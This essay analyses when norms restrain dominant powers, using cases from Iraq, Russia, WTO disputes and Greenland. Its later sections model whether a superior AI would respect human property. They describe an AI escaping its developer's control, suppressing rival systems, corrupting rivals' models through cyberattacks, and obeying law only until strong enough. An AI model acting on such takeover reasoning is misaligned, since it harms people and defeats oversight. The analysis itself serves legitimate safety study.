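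The Philippines won a complete legal victory in the South China Sea case but gained little from it. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. China had refused to take part and called the ruling void. The Philippines' new president, Rodrigo Duterte, did not press the ruling and sought Chinese investment. A few months later China let Filipinos fish again near Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef. This was a small step toward what the tribunal had required, but China presented it as a favor to a friendly government. Relations later worsened, and in 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases. These closer military ties between the Philippines and the United States were the main penalty China faced for its conduct.

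### Iraq and the soft-balancing debate

The 2003 invasion of Iraq tested whether other states could restrain the United States when it was stronger than any coalition likely to form against it. The United States and Britain asked the Security Council to authorize the war, failed to win enough votes, and invaded without its approval. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war but did not threaten sanctions. Turkey's parliament failed to pass a motion to let about 62,000 American troops attack from Turkish territory. More members voted for the motion than against it, but it fell three votes short of the required majority.

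In 2005 the political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul each described such conduct as soft balancing, in which states use diplomacy, institutions and economic policy to obstruct a stronger state without challenging it militarily. Pape's examples included denying the stronger state bases, delaying it through diplomatic procedures and forming trade blocs that exclude it. Paul thought Russia and China had also practiced soft balancing in 1999, when they opposed NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo. Their opposition did not stop the bombing, which lasted 78 days.

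Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied the same year that the supposed balancers mostly had other motives. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was fighting a close election and the war was unpopular. Turkish legislators worried about their economy and about Kurdish separatism. Russia wanted the money from the arms and reactor sales that Pape's side counted as balancing. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, these governments would have behaved much the same way toward a weaker United States.

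The evidence on motives is persuasive, but a base that Turkey closes for domestic reasons is just as unavailable to an invader. The motive matters more for deterrence, which depends on what the violator expects. American commanders had expected Turkey to agree and kept a division's equipment waiting in ships off its coast. A reaction that depends on the timing of a German election or three votes in Ankara is hard to foresee, so it can hurt the violator without preventing the violation.

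The United States also had to pay for almost all of the Iraq war itself, and had spent roughly $800 billion by 2014. Allies had covered about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorized. Only part of this difference was a penalty for acting without authorization. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had paid in 1991 because Iraq had invaded one and threatened the other, and that war lasted only weeks.

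Soft balancing did not last long after the invasion. In May 2003 the Security Council recognized the occupation by 14 votes to none. American troops left in 2011, after a long insurgency, a change of president and failed talks with Iraq on legal immunity for any troops who stayed. Pape's supporters can fairly answer that soft balancing is meant to delay and frustrate a strong state, not defeat it. Even by that standard the effect was modest, since American forces took Baghdad in three weeks without the northern front.

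### Russia since 2022

The coalition that responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine was far more determined. Its members produced more than half the world's output. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, restricted exports of advanced technology and cut back their purchases of Russian energy. The International Monetary Fund predicted in April 2022 that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. The economy shrank by less than 2 percent and grew for the next two years.

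Russia survived the sanctions largely because it found other customers. India got about 2 percent of its imported oil from Russia before the war and was soon getting more than a third. In the balance-of-power models, a coalition with a majority of all resources wins, but an economic coalition with a majority can still fail if enough buyers remain outside it.

Russia withdrew from the area around Kyiv and later from the city of Kherson because Ukraine's army forced it to. Nearly four years after the invasion, Russia still held about a fifth of the country. The coalition had its greatest effect by arming and financing Ukraine, which was much less dangerous than fighting a nuclear state itself. Finland and Sweden also joined NATO, which more than doubled the length of the alliance's land border with Russia. This was a setback for Russia, which had said it wanted to stop NATO's expansion, although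 both countries joined to protect themselves and not to punish Russia.

Russian leaders may have expected a much weaker response to their 2022 invasion of Ukraine than they got. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western sanctions were limited, and a year later European companies agreed to help build another pipeline for Russian gas. When a coalition punishes one violation lightly, the violator lowers its estimate of p, the chance of serious punishment for the next. The 2022 sanctions came too late to correct Russia's estimate before the invasion, but other governments considering an invasion may have learned from them.

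### Trade retaliation and the size of the complainant

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a country that wins a trade case retaliate if the loser does not comply. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, brought a case against the United States in 2003 for blocking its online gambling companies. Antigua won and asked for $3.4 billion a year in retaliation. In December 2007, an arbitrator allowed it to suspend $21 million a year in intellectual property rights held by American companies (Wohl 2009, *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*).

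Antigua argued that sanctions on American goods would barely affect the United States but would greatly harm Antigua's own economy (ASIL, *The WTO Gambling Dispute*). Ignoring copyrights and patents was a better way to retaliate, because American companies own so many of them. But Antigua had not done this by 2014 (IP-Watch 2014). American officials had warned that "government-authorized piracy" would ruin the chances of a settlement and discourage investors.

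Antigua has therefore collected nothing. Its government said in January 2025 that a settlement might take another generation (Jamaica Observer, *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute*, 2025). Antigua could have taken $21 million a year in retaliation, or about $400 million from 2008 through 2026. The Jamaica Observer (2016) put Antigua's annual output at $1 billion and America's at $17,947 billion, so the award was worth about 2 percent of Antigua's economy each year and about one dollar in every 850,000 of America's.

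Larger complainants have done much better under the same rules.

| Complainant and dispute | Retaliation it could threaten | American response |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, steel tariffs, 2003 | Tariffs on $2.2 billion of goods | Ended the steel tariffs more than a year early |
| Brazil, cotton subsidies, 2010 | Up to $829 million in one year | Paid Brazil $147 million a year, and later $300 million to settle |
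| Antigua, online gambling, since 2007 | $21 million a year | Neither paid nor opened its market |

The European Union aimed its threatened tariffs at products from politically important states, including Florida oranges. The threat was probably not the only reason President George W. Bush ended the steel tariffs, since he said they had already achieved their purpose and American companies that used steel also wanted them gone. The effect of Brazil's threat is clearer. The United States began to pay Brazil just as Brazil was about to retaliate, but it kept subsidizing cotton, so it was in effect paying to continue the subsidies.

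The United States has since weakened the system that authorized these sanctions. It blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now appeal to a body with no judges and leave the winner waiting indefinitely for permission to retaliate. Even when a great power cannot avoid losing under a rule, it may be able to disable the institution that enforces the rule.

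### The threats over Greenland

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, gives the EU a legal means of countering economic threats and comes close to being a written norm against coercion. It applies when a foreign state restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt or drop a policy. Officials must consider whether the foreign state has a legitimate, internationally recognized concern, which helps distinguish extortion from punishment.

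The EU's permitted responses include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, banking, investment and intellectual property rights. They may not exceed the injury to the EU. This limit makes the instrument harder to abuse but a weaker deterrent. If a country would gain 10 from coercion that causes an injury of 8, the coercion remains profitable even if the EU is certain to respond.

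The procedure is also slow. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states have up to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. Talks with the foreign state come next. If the talks fail, a committee of member states has to approve the response, which cannot go ahead if the committee reaches no decision.

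The dispute over Greenland was an obvious occasion to use the instrument. In January 2026, Denmark and seven European allies sent small groups of military personnel to the island, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom that President Donald Trump wanted for the United States. According to Cook's *EU seeks to reassure a Trump-rattled Greenland* (2026), the deployment was meant to show support for Greenland's sovereignty. Trump responded by threatening all eight countries with tariffs of 10 percent from February 1 and 25 percent from June 1. *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, says it is hard to think of a clearer case of economic coercion.

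The EU did not trigger the instrument. At an urgent meeting on January 18, member states chose to try diplomacy first, according to Euronews' *EU holds back trade ‘bazooka’ as it seeks diplomatic solution* (2026). On January 21, Trump ruled out using force and dropped the tariff threat, saying he had reached the "framework of a future deal" with the head of NATO.

Analysts disagree about why he retreated. Chatham House's *Trump's Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) credited the deterrent power of the Anti-Coercion Instrument. This is doubtful, because his tariffs would have started within two weeks and the instrument would probably have taken months. The EU could have responded faster with tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which it had prepared in 2025 and then suspended until February 7, 2026. The Parliament Magazine's *As Trump ramps up 'coercive' push for Greenland*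 (2026) pointed out that the EU only had to let the suspension lapse. This arrangement makes a coalition easier to organize, because the sanction begins automatically unless the members agree to stop it.

Investors probably mattered too. American shares fell 2.1 percent on January 20, the day before the reversal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Tariff Backpedal Rewards Faithful TACO Dip Buyers* (2026). Brookings' *What follows President Trump’s decision to step back* (2026) attributes the reversal to both European countermeasures and falling markets. Their effects are hard to separate because investors were selling partly out of fear of a trade war. A threat of retaliation can hurt a stronger agent before anyone carries it out, if the agent's own citizens believe it.

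The United States still gained from the agreement it signed with Denmark and Greenland in September 2026, which lets it expand its existing base and open new defense areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. Percival (2026), in *Trump secures Greenland military deal*, reports that Washington also gets a say over sensitive foreign investments and that the agreement has no expiry date. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. Greenland's parliament approved the agreement by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's by 109 to none.

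Coercion gained Washington only what Denmark would not have granted without it. A 1951 treaty already let the American military operate almost freely in Greenland, so Washington might have obtained most of the military terms by asking. Asking alone is less likely to have secured the say over investments. The norm against taking territory held, though the United States seems to have profited from threatening to break it.

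The Anti-Coercion Instrument is hard to use in disputes other than Greenland too. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (2026) examined 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected seven states, and a qualified majority requires at least 15, so at least eight governments with no direct stake would always have had to risk retaliation on behalf of others. The paper proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control of the response. Zurstrassen and Schaupp's *Europe needs new trade tools* (2026) also treats the constraint as political, since the EU already has the legal powers it needs.

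The Commission plans to propose another trade instrument on December 9, 2026. It would let the EU restrict access to its market before an investigation is complete, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026). The Commission is also preparing a way for members to compensate those that suffer coercion or retaliation. Most members hesitate because they fear such harm, and a faster procedure alone would not address that fear as compensation does.

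### China's reply to American tariffs

China did not need a coalition to retaliate when the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent in April 2025. It imposed its own tariffs and began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric cars and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some car factories soon had to halt production. In May the United States cut its new tariffs to 30 percent, and China cut its own to 10 percent.

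China announced much broader rare earth controls in October 2025, and Trump threatened another 100 percent tariff. The two governments then agreed to a truce. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), China paused the October measures for a year, then extended the pause in November 2026 to January 10, 2027. The licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force.

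American officials had other reasons to reduce the tariffs, which were hurting American importers and alarming investors. But while both China and Antigua threatened something the United States valued, only China could withhold enough of it to do serious harm.

China's controls were poorly targeted for enforcing a norm. The licensing rules covered exports to every country, including those that had not raised tariffs, and European manufacturers suffered shortages. The October rules also applied to foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Like the Hansa's embargoes, the controls could also be used to extract concessions, and each side could accuse the other of coercion.

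### Whether norms bind only the weak

Allison's claim about international courts needs some qualification. In 2013 Russia seized a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship and arrested the 30 people aboard. It refused to take part in the legal cases that followed. But within weeks of an international tribunal's order, it freed the detainees under an amnesty that let it avoid admitting fault. In 2019 it paid the Netherlands €2.7 million, half of what arbitrators had awarded. Russia had little at stake, and great powers seem most willing to comply when G, the gain from the violation, is small.

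Like the record of medieval embargoes, a list of violations leaves out successful deterrence. Suppose great powers are tempted to break a norm 100 times. Fear of the consequences stops them 60 times, and outside pressure reverses 4 of the 40 violations that follow. Someone who studies only the violations will find that pressure worked 10 percent of the time, although fear and pressure together changed the outcome in 64 of the 100 cases. But the record would look the same if great powers had been tempted only 40 times and fear had never stopped them. A list of violations therefore cannot prove that norms are useless or that they deter great powers.

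Government archives sometimes contain evidence of a norm violation that a state considered but did not commit. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald found American officials complaining in 1953 that public revulsion against atomic weapons limited their options in Korea. She argued that this revulsion, which grew into what she called a nuclear taboo, helps explain why the United States did not use such weapons there or in Vietnam, even though neither North Korea nor North Vietnam could have retaliated with their own. The officials in 1953 also worried about Soviet intervention and doubted that the weapons would be militarily useful. Still, because people rarely complain about constraints they do not feel, the complaints are better evidence that the revulsion restrained these officials than silence in the records would be.

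The decline of conquest is another sign that norms may have restrained strong states. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro calculated that states conquered over 90 percent less territory per year after 1948 than between 1816 and 1928. They credit the outlawing of war, but nuclear weapons, American alliances and the falling economic value of land are other plausible causes. Dan Altman, a political scientist, found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare while seizures of small areas continued. Governments that take a small area usually hope the victim will give it up to avoid a war. China, for example, built its artificial islands in the South China Sea on reefs that nobody was prepared to fight over.

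## When the stronger agent expects to be overtaken

In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and no coalition could have forced it to respect a norm. Yet between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, which all limited its freedom to some extent. It may have done so partly because a dominant state could need the protection of rules once it is weaker. If this motive is strong enough, a norm could restrain even an agent stronger than all the others together.

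### Strategic restraint after a victory

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, describes winning a major war as a windfall of power. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It does this through what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, tying itself and the others into institutions that are hard to leave.

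Suppose a state expects to be dominant for 20 years and weak for the next 20. It could exploit its position and get 9 units a year while dominant and 3 a year while weak, or 240 in all. Under agreed rules it would get 7 a year throughout, or 280. If the rules collapsed when it declined, its total would be 200, because it would get 3 a year from then on. The state therefore does better under the rules if they are more likely than not to last through its decline and it values later years as much as early ones.

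Ikenberry's main cases are the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The leading state relied more on institutions each time. Britain and its allies discussed a general security guarantee after defeating Napoleon, but the idea failed mainly because the governments could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy depended on the tsar's personal and rather eccentric views. In 1919 more of the powers were democracies and a bargain was within reach, but Ikenberry thinks Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power helped ruin it. The settlement of 1945 went furthest. The United States was far stronger than its partners, which made them eager for commitments, and its open political system let them see how it made decisions and try to influence them.

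Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, applied the argument to a future in which China and India had risen. He argued that rules the United States established while dominant would partly protect its interests "after unipolarity", and that new regional institutions could make China's conduct more predictable. American officials would have reason to loosen these commitments only if they believed U.S. dominance would last forever.

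But Ikenberry's comparison of Europe and East Asia suggests that fear of decline was not the main motive for American restraint. The United States joined a multilateral alliance in Europe but made mostly bilateral agreements in East Asia, which restricted it less. Its long-term prospects were the same in both regions. Ikenberry attributes the difference to what the United States wanted from each region at the time. It could not unite Western Europe against communism by force alone, so it had to bargain, whereas in East Asia it was more dominant and wanted less. Its restraint in Europe therefore looks much like that of a medieval ruler who protected merchants because he needed their trade.

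### Why leaders leave such bargains

A state that binds itself can usually unbind itself when the bargain becomes too burdensome. Glaser (2019) argues that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its own use of force when the stakes are high enough. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of postwar settlements but doubted that institutions could limit a dominant state's power. Ikenberry answers that a state loses something by leaving. But a state that would lose 3 units by leaving will still leave if it can gain 10.

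The United States has recently been leaving institutions that it once supported. *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO* (Schaefer, 2026) notes that one of President Trump's first actions in his second term was to order a review of every international organization that the country belongs to or funds. In September 2026 the United States withdrew from the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body it had joined in 2000. *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (Lee, 2026) reports that only Russia and Belarus had left before. This withdrawal is weak evidence, because the United States gave up little by belonging and got little protection from it. Its earlier decision to disable the WTO's appeals body is stronger evidence, because those judges could also have ruled against China, the country most likely to overtake it.

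Expecting to decline can even make a dominant state more aggressive. In the special issue that Ikenberry and colleagues introduced in 2009, Jervis argued that such a state has strong incentives to change the order because nobody can stop it, its interests and fears grow with its power, and people worry more about the future when they are happy with the present. It may try to remove possible threats instead of preparing to live under someone else's rules.

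The institutions also have to bind whoever overtakes the leader. Glaser points out that the American-led order never included the Soviet Union and only partly includes China and Russia. Germany and Japan accepted its restrictions, but they were not the states most likely to replace the United States. Glaser adds that a sufficiently powerful state may eventually be able to revise an order. This would apply to a successor as well as the founder.

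### What a violation has to change

Suppose a strong agent can gain 10 by breaking a norm now, but has a 30 percent chance of being overtaken later and would lose 50 if its successor respects no norm. The expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15 exceeds the gain of 10, so restraint seems worthwhile.

This comparison is misleading, because the successor might abuse the agent however well it behaves today, or spare it however badly it behaves. Only the harm that the violation itself brings about should count. Let r be the chance of being overtaken, L the loss from abuse by a successor, and Δ the amount by which today's violation raises the chance of that abuse. Restraint pays when

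r × Δ × L > G,

where G is again the gain from the violation. Here 15 × Δ has to exceed 10, so the violation must raise the chance of later abuse by more than two-thirds, or about 67 percentage points. A rise from 20 to 90 percent would be enough, but a rise from 20 to 80 percent would not. If the chance of abuse is already one-third or more, no possible increase is large enough.

| Chance of being overtaken (r) | Expected loss if abuse is certain (r × L) | Rise in the chance of abuse needed for restraint to pay |
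|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 | No rise is enough |
| 30 percent | 15 | More than 67 points |
| 60 percent | 30 | More than 33 points |
| 90 percent | 45 | More than 22 points |

Repeated opportunities make restraint harder to justify. An agent that could gain 10 in each of five years would give up 50 by keeping the norm, but would still save at most 15.

A single violation could plausibly raise the chance of later abuse by destroying an institution that would have bound the successor, setting a precedent, or leading the successor to punish the violator. In a game that the economist Peter Hammond described in 1975, each generation supports its elders because the next one will refuse to support anyone who did not. This works only if successors know how their predecessors behaved, treat them accordingly, and expect successors of their own. A generation that knows it is the last has no reason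 to support its elders. The generation before it can foresee this, so it has no reason to support its own elders either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation.

The Melians made a similar argument to the Athenian envoys in 416 BC. In Thucydides's account, they said that Athens should preserve the right of people in danger to appeal to fairness, because its own fall would bring terrible vengeance. The envoys replied that they were not afraid of being conquered by Sparta, since ruling powers were less dangerous to the defeated than rebellious subjects were.

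The envoys were largely right about Sparta. When Athens surrendered in 404 BC, Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy it. Xenophon writes that the Spartans refused to enslave a city that had served Greece in its greatest danger, the Persian invasion 75 years earlier. Sparta may also have wanted Athens to survive as a counterweight to Thebes. Athens lost its empire, most of its ships and its long walls, but its people were not massacred or enslaved as the Melians had been. The Spartans' stated reason suggests that past conduct can affect how a successor treats the power it replaces, but the massacre at Melos apparently had little effect on their decision.

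### Whether AI systems would respect property

Some people who write about AI think that AI systems' fear of later systems could protect human property. They expect AI systems to become much richer and more capable than people, who would live on investments and pensions. But newer systems would make each AI obsolete, so an AI that wanted to keep what it owned would have reason to uphold laws protecting weaker owners. Similarly, younger people today could seize the wealth of everyone over 80, but they might then worry that their own would be taken next.

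The frequent replacement of AI systems strengthens this argument. If an AI has a 90 percent chance of being overtaken, the required rise in the chance of abuse falls from 67 percentage points to 22. The comparison with old age has limits, though, because most young people expect to grow old, and old people can vote and have relatives who care about them. An obsolete AI might also not mind losing its property to a successor with the same goals, in which case L would be close to zero.

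A more serious problem is that AI systems could respect one another's property but not that of humans. Human societies have often excluded some groups in this way. In *Johnson v. McIntosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not give private buyers a title that American courts would recognize. Settlers kept taking Native land without much weakening their own property rights against one another. Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of being overtaken, and taking human property would raise its chance of later abuse by only 5 percentage points. If abuse would mean a loss of 50, the AI would gain 10 for an added expected loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.25.

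An AI might hesitate to endorse a line between humans and machines because a much stronger successor could put the AI on the wrong side of it. Obsolete systems may seem as different from the newest ones as humans do. But that line is easy to recognize, and a successor could adopt it to keep its own property safe. The future-protection argument is stronger if systems differ by small steps, with no obvious place to draw a line.

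A dominant system could also prevent successors from appearing. *Superintelligence 8*, from a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses the word "singleton" for an agent that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. If such an agent can expect to stay in that position, r is close to zero and the condition does not restrain it.

Even an imperfect ability to suppress rivals can be enough. Suppose again that the agent has a 30 percent chance of being overtaken. The chance that a successor would abuse it is 10 percent if it had kept the norm and 90 percent if it had broken it. For 5 units, the agent can suppress rivals and cut the chance of being overtaken to 5 percent.

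| Strategy | Gain | Cost of suppression | Expected later loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the norm | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Break it and leave rivals alone | 10 | 0 | 13.5 | −3.5 |
| Break it and suppress rivals | 10 | 5 | 2.25 | +2.75 |

Because the agent can suppress its rivals, it does best by breaking the norm and attacking those who might overtake it. If it could not suppress them, it would keep the norm. The prospect of future protection is therefore most useful for restraining a system that expects to be overtaken and can do little to prevent it. Whether a system is in that position depends partly on how fast leads in AI grow or close. A system that merely needs more time could also obey the law until it was strong enough to stop obeying.

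### Norms held by stronger agents elsewhere

An AI that had defeated every rival on Earth might still be weaker than some other agent. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations in a vast universe, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom suggests that these entities may share norms, and that people should design any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) to respect those norms.

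A dominant AI could not prevent the host from arising, because in most versions of the idea the host already exists. Bostrom describes two ways the host could influence an agent beyond its direct control. The agent might later come within the host's reach, for instance by meeting a more advanced civilization. Or the host might predict how the agent will behave and, depending on that prediction, do something elsewhere that the agent cares about. In either case the host would be responding directly to the agent's conduct, so the link between a violation and its consequences could be stronger than with an ordinary successor.

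Bostrom expects a superintelligence to comply with cosmic norms if it has self-interested reasons to do so. If the only reasons are moral, it might need moral motives to comply. Some self-interested reasons may depend on uncertainty. An AI that does not know whether anyone more powerful can reach it might behave cautiously, then stop if it learned that nobody could.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay, lists the assumptions behind Bostrom's proposal. Advanced civilizations would have to be rational in some useful sense, coordinate over enormous distances and have stable preferences about the universe at large. Some of those preferences would have to give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17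 percent.

An AI would also have to guess what the host wanted. Suppose it could gain 10 units of value by seizing human property and saw a 1 percent chance that the host would punish it for doing so. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 units to deter it. An AI with ambitions for the whole universe might have that much to lose, but it might also see a 1 percent chance that the host would give it an equally large reward for gathering resources quickly, which would cancel the threat.

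Even a host that enforced its norms might not protect people. Bostrom lists several ways it could weigh competing interests, including one vote per person, one per civilization and one per computing operation. If votes were counted by computing operation, humans could count for very little beside a large AI. The 2026 essay likewise suggests that some norms might apply only to the most powerful civilizations. It also distinguishes norms from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible loss to itself. A host that imposed its wishes in this way could restrain an AI on Earth while facing no restraint itself.

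## Whether an AI lead would outweigh everyone else combined

An AI that could keep its rivals from ever catching up would have little reason to respect norms so that they would protect it later. Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to take control of the world. In the balance-of-power models, this corresponds to an agent stronger than all the others combined. A developer can be well ahead of its competitors and still be far from having this advantage.

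The lead could belong to a state or company that owns the leading AI, or to the AI itself. Others can punish a company through its shareholders, staff, bank accounts or home government. A state is harder to punish, but states have long experience of bargaining with each other. An AI acting for itself would start with much less power, because under present law it owns nothing, it runs on other people's computers, and its developer can retrain it or shut it down. It would have to escape that control, or win over the people who exercise it, before its abilities added to its own power. Outsiders might not notice the change, because a government that believes it commands the leading AI could be following the advice of a system with different aims.

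### When a lead becomes decisive

Analysts usually express leads in AI in months, but a lead of six months can be a slight advantage or an overwhelming one. Suppose that everyone's AI doubles in capability every D months. A developer that is T months ahead then has a system

2^(T/D)

times as capable as its nearest rival's. With a six-month lead, that is about 1.4 times if capability doubles every year, 4 times if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. A short lead is decisive only if the doubling time is much shorter still.

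Whether doubling times will become that short depends on the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much faster an AI can improve AI as it becomes more capable. If a system that is twice as capable also makes twice as much progress per month, growth is exponential. If it makes less progress than that, each doubling takes longer than the last and rivals have time to catch up.

Returns may well diminish, since developers have had to keep multiplying the computing power they use in training to get the same further reduction in a model's errors. Training time also limits progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs, so a developer with a six-month lead could finish only one or two before its rivals reached its starting point. An AI that could improve without retraining, for example by rewriting the software around it,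 would not have to wait for these runs.

AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recently investigated this at Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that progress at Anthropic is at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

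nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer whose comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* dates from 2024, suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, roughly doubled its pace in 2024 when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, perhaps because the same one-time gain reached it later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. At 80 percent reliability, they imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data show, and 41 times as long as Google's.

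Even a much more capable system would need time to turn its capability into control. The fastest way may be a cyberattack that shuts down rivals' computers or quietly corrupts their models during training. Its success would depend on the balance between attack and defense, which is hard to predict when both sides use advanced AI. Defenders know their own systems, and in a close race their AI would be almost as good as the attacker's. Winning political power or buying up competitors would probably take years, and a lead of a few months would be over by then.

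### Crossing the majority threshold

Suppose a leader holds 20 of 100 units of resources and doubles them every three months. Its rivals hold the other 80 and double theirs every nine months.

| Months | Leader | Rivals together | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 percent |
| 3 | 40 | 101 | 28 percent |
| 6 | 80 | 127 | 39 percent |
| 9 | 160 | 160 | 50 percent |
| 12 | 320 | 202 | 61 percent |

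After nine months, the leader and its rivals combined have 160 units each, and from then on no coalition of the rivals can outmatch the leader. The leader spends only a little over three months in the range where Fiammenghi thinks it would face an effective coalition. The European Commission may take longer than that just to examine a case of economic coercion.

These results depend heavily on the growth rates. If the leader doubled every six months instead of every three, it would need three years to match everyone else combined. Diminishing returns could keep it from ever doing so. If its first doubling took three months and each later one took 50 percent longer than the one before, its share would peak at about 40 percent after 14 months and then fall.

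The rivals' rate is realistic for hardware. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The leader's rate, a doubling every three months, is much faster than hardware alone could support. OpenAI has recently quadrupled its computing power each year, or doubled it every six months, so the leader would also need large gains from better software. But better software does not double a country's factories, farmland or army, so the example adds up things that would grow at very different speeds.

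A slower version could already be under way. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they had 20 percent and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would pass half in a little over three years and reach about 80 percent within five. But they are rivals, so neither would have a majority when their combined share passed half. They may also be unable to keep up this pace. Epoch AI calculates that once they used most of the world's AI chips, annual investment of around $1 trillion would have to more than double each year for them to keep quadrupling, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

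### How close the race is

No developer had an obviously decisive lead in late 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines AI models' results on dozens of tests into a single scale. OpenAI led this index for a while after its acceleration in 2024, but nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic has since taken the lead. In 2024 and 2025, the best models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at most about seven months behind the trend for the leading models.

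Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

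If a leader's AI doubled in capability every three months and rivals could copy each advance four months later, the leader would stay about 2.5 times as capable as each rival. That ratio would grow only if the leader's progress accelerated or copying became harder. Companies also have stronger models than the ones they have released, so comparisons of public models may understate the largest lead.

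In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which gave outsiders a rare look at its internal progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. On average, the probability that the models gave to each correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

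The cause of this acceleration is uncertain. gw thinks that OpenAI probably fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, in which case the pace may not last. If AI is doing the research, the pace may increase further.

A faster fall in loss is also poor evidence of growing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The sudden change in loss does not appear in two indexes of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that some models make better use of long answers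 than others.

It is also hard to tell from loss which company is ahead. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different data and divide text into different units. OpenAI has proposed common limits, based partly on loss, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic worries that such limits would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. A coalition trying to keep a leader below the majority threshold would have the same problem, because the leader could grow in whatever way the coalition was not measuring.

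### Who has the computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and it is very unevenly distributed. The country figures below come from Epoch AI, as reported in a Taiwanese news article, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The company figures come directly from Epoch AI.

| Holder | Share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|
| United States | 72 percent of what the world has acquired since 2022 |
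| China | About 10 percent |
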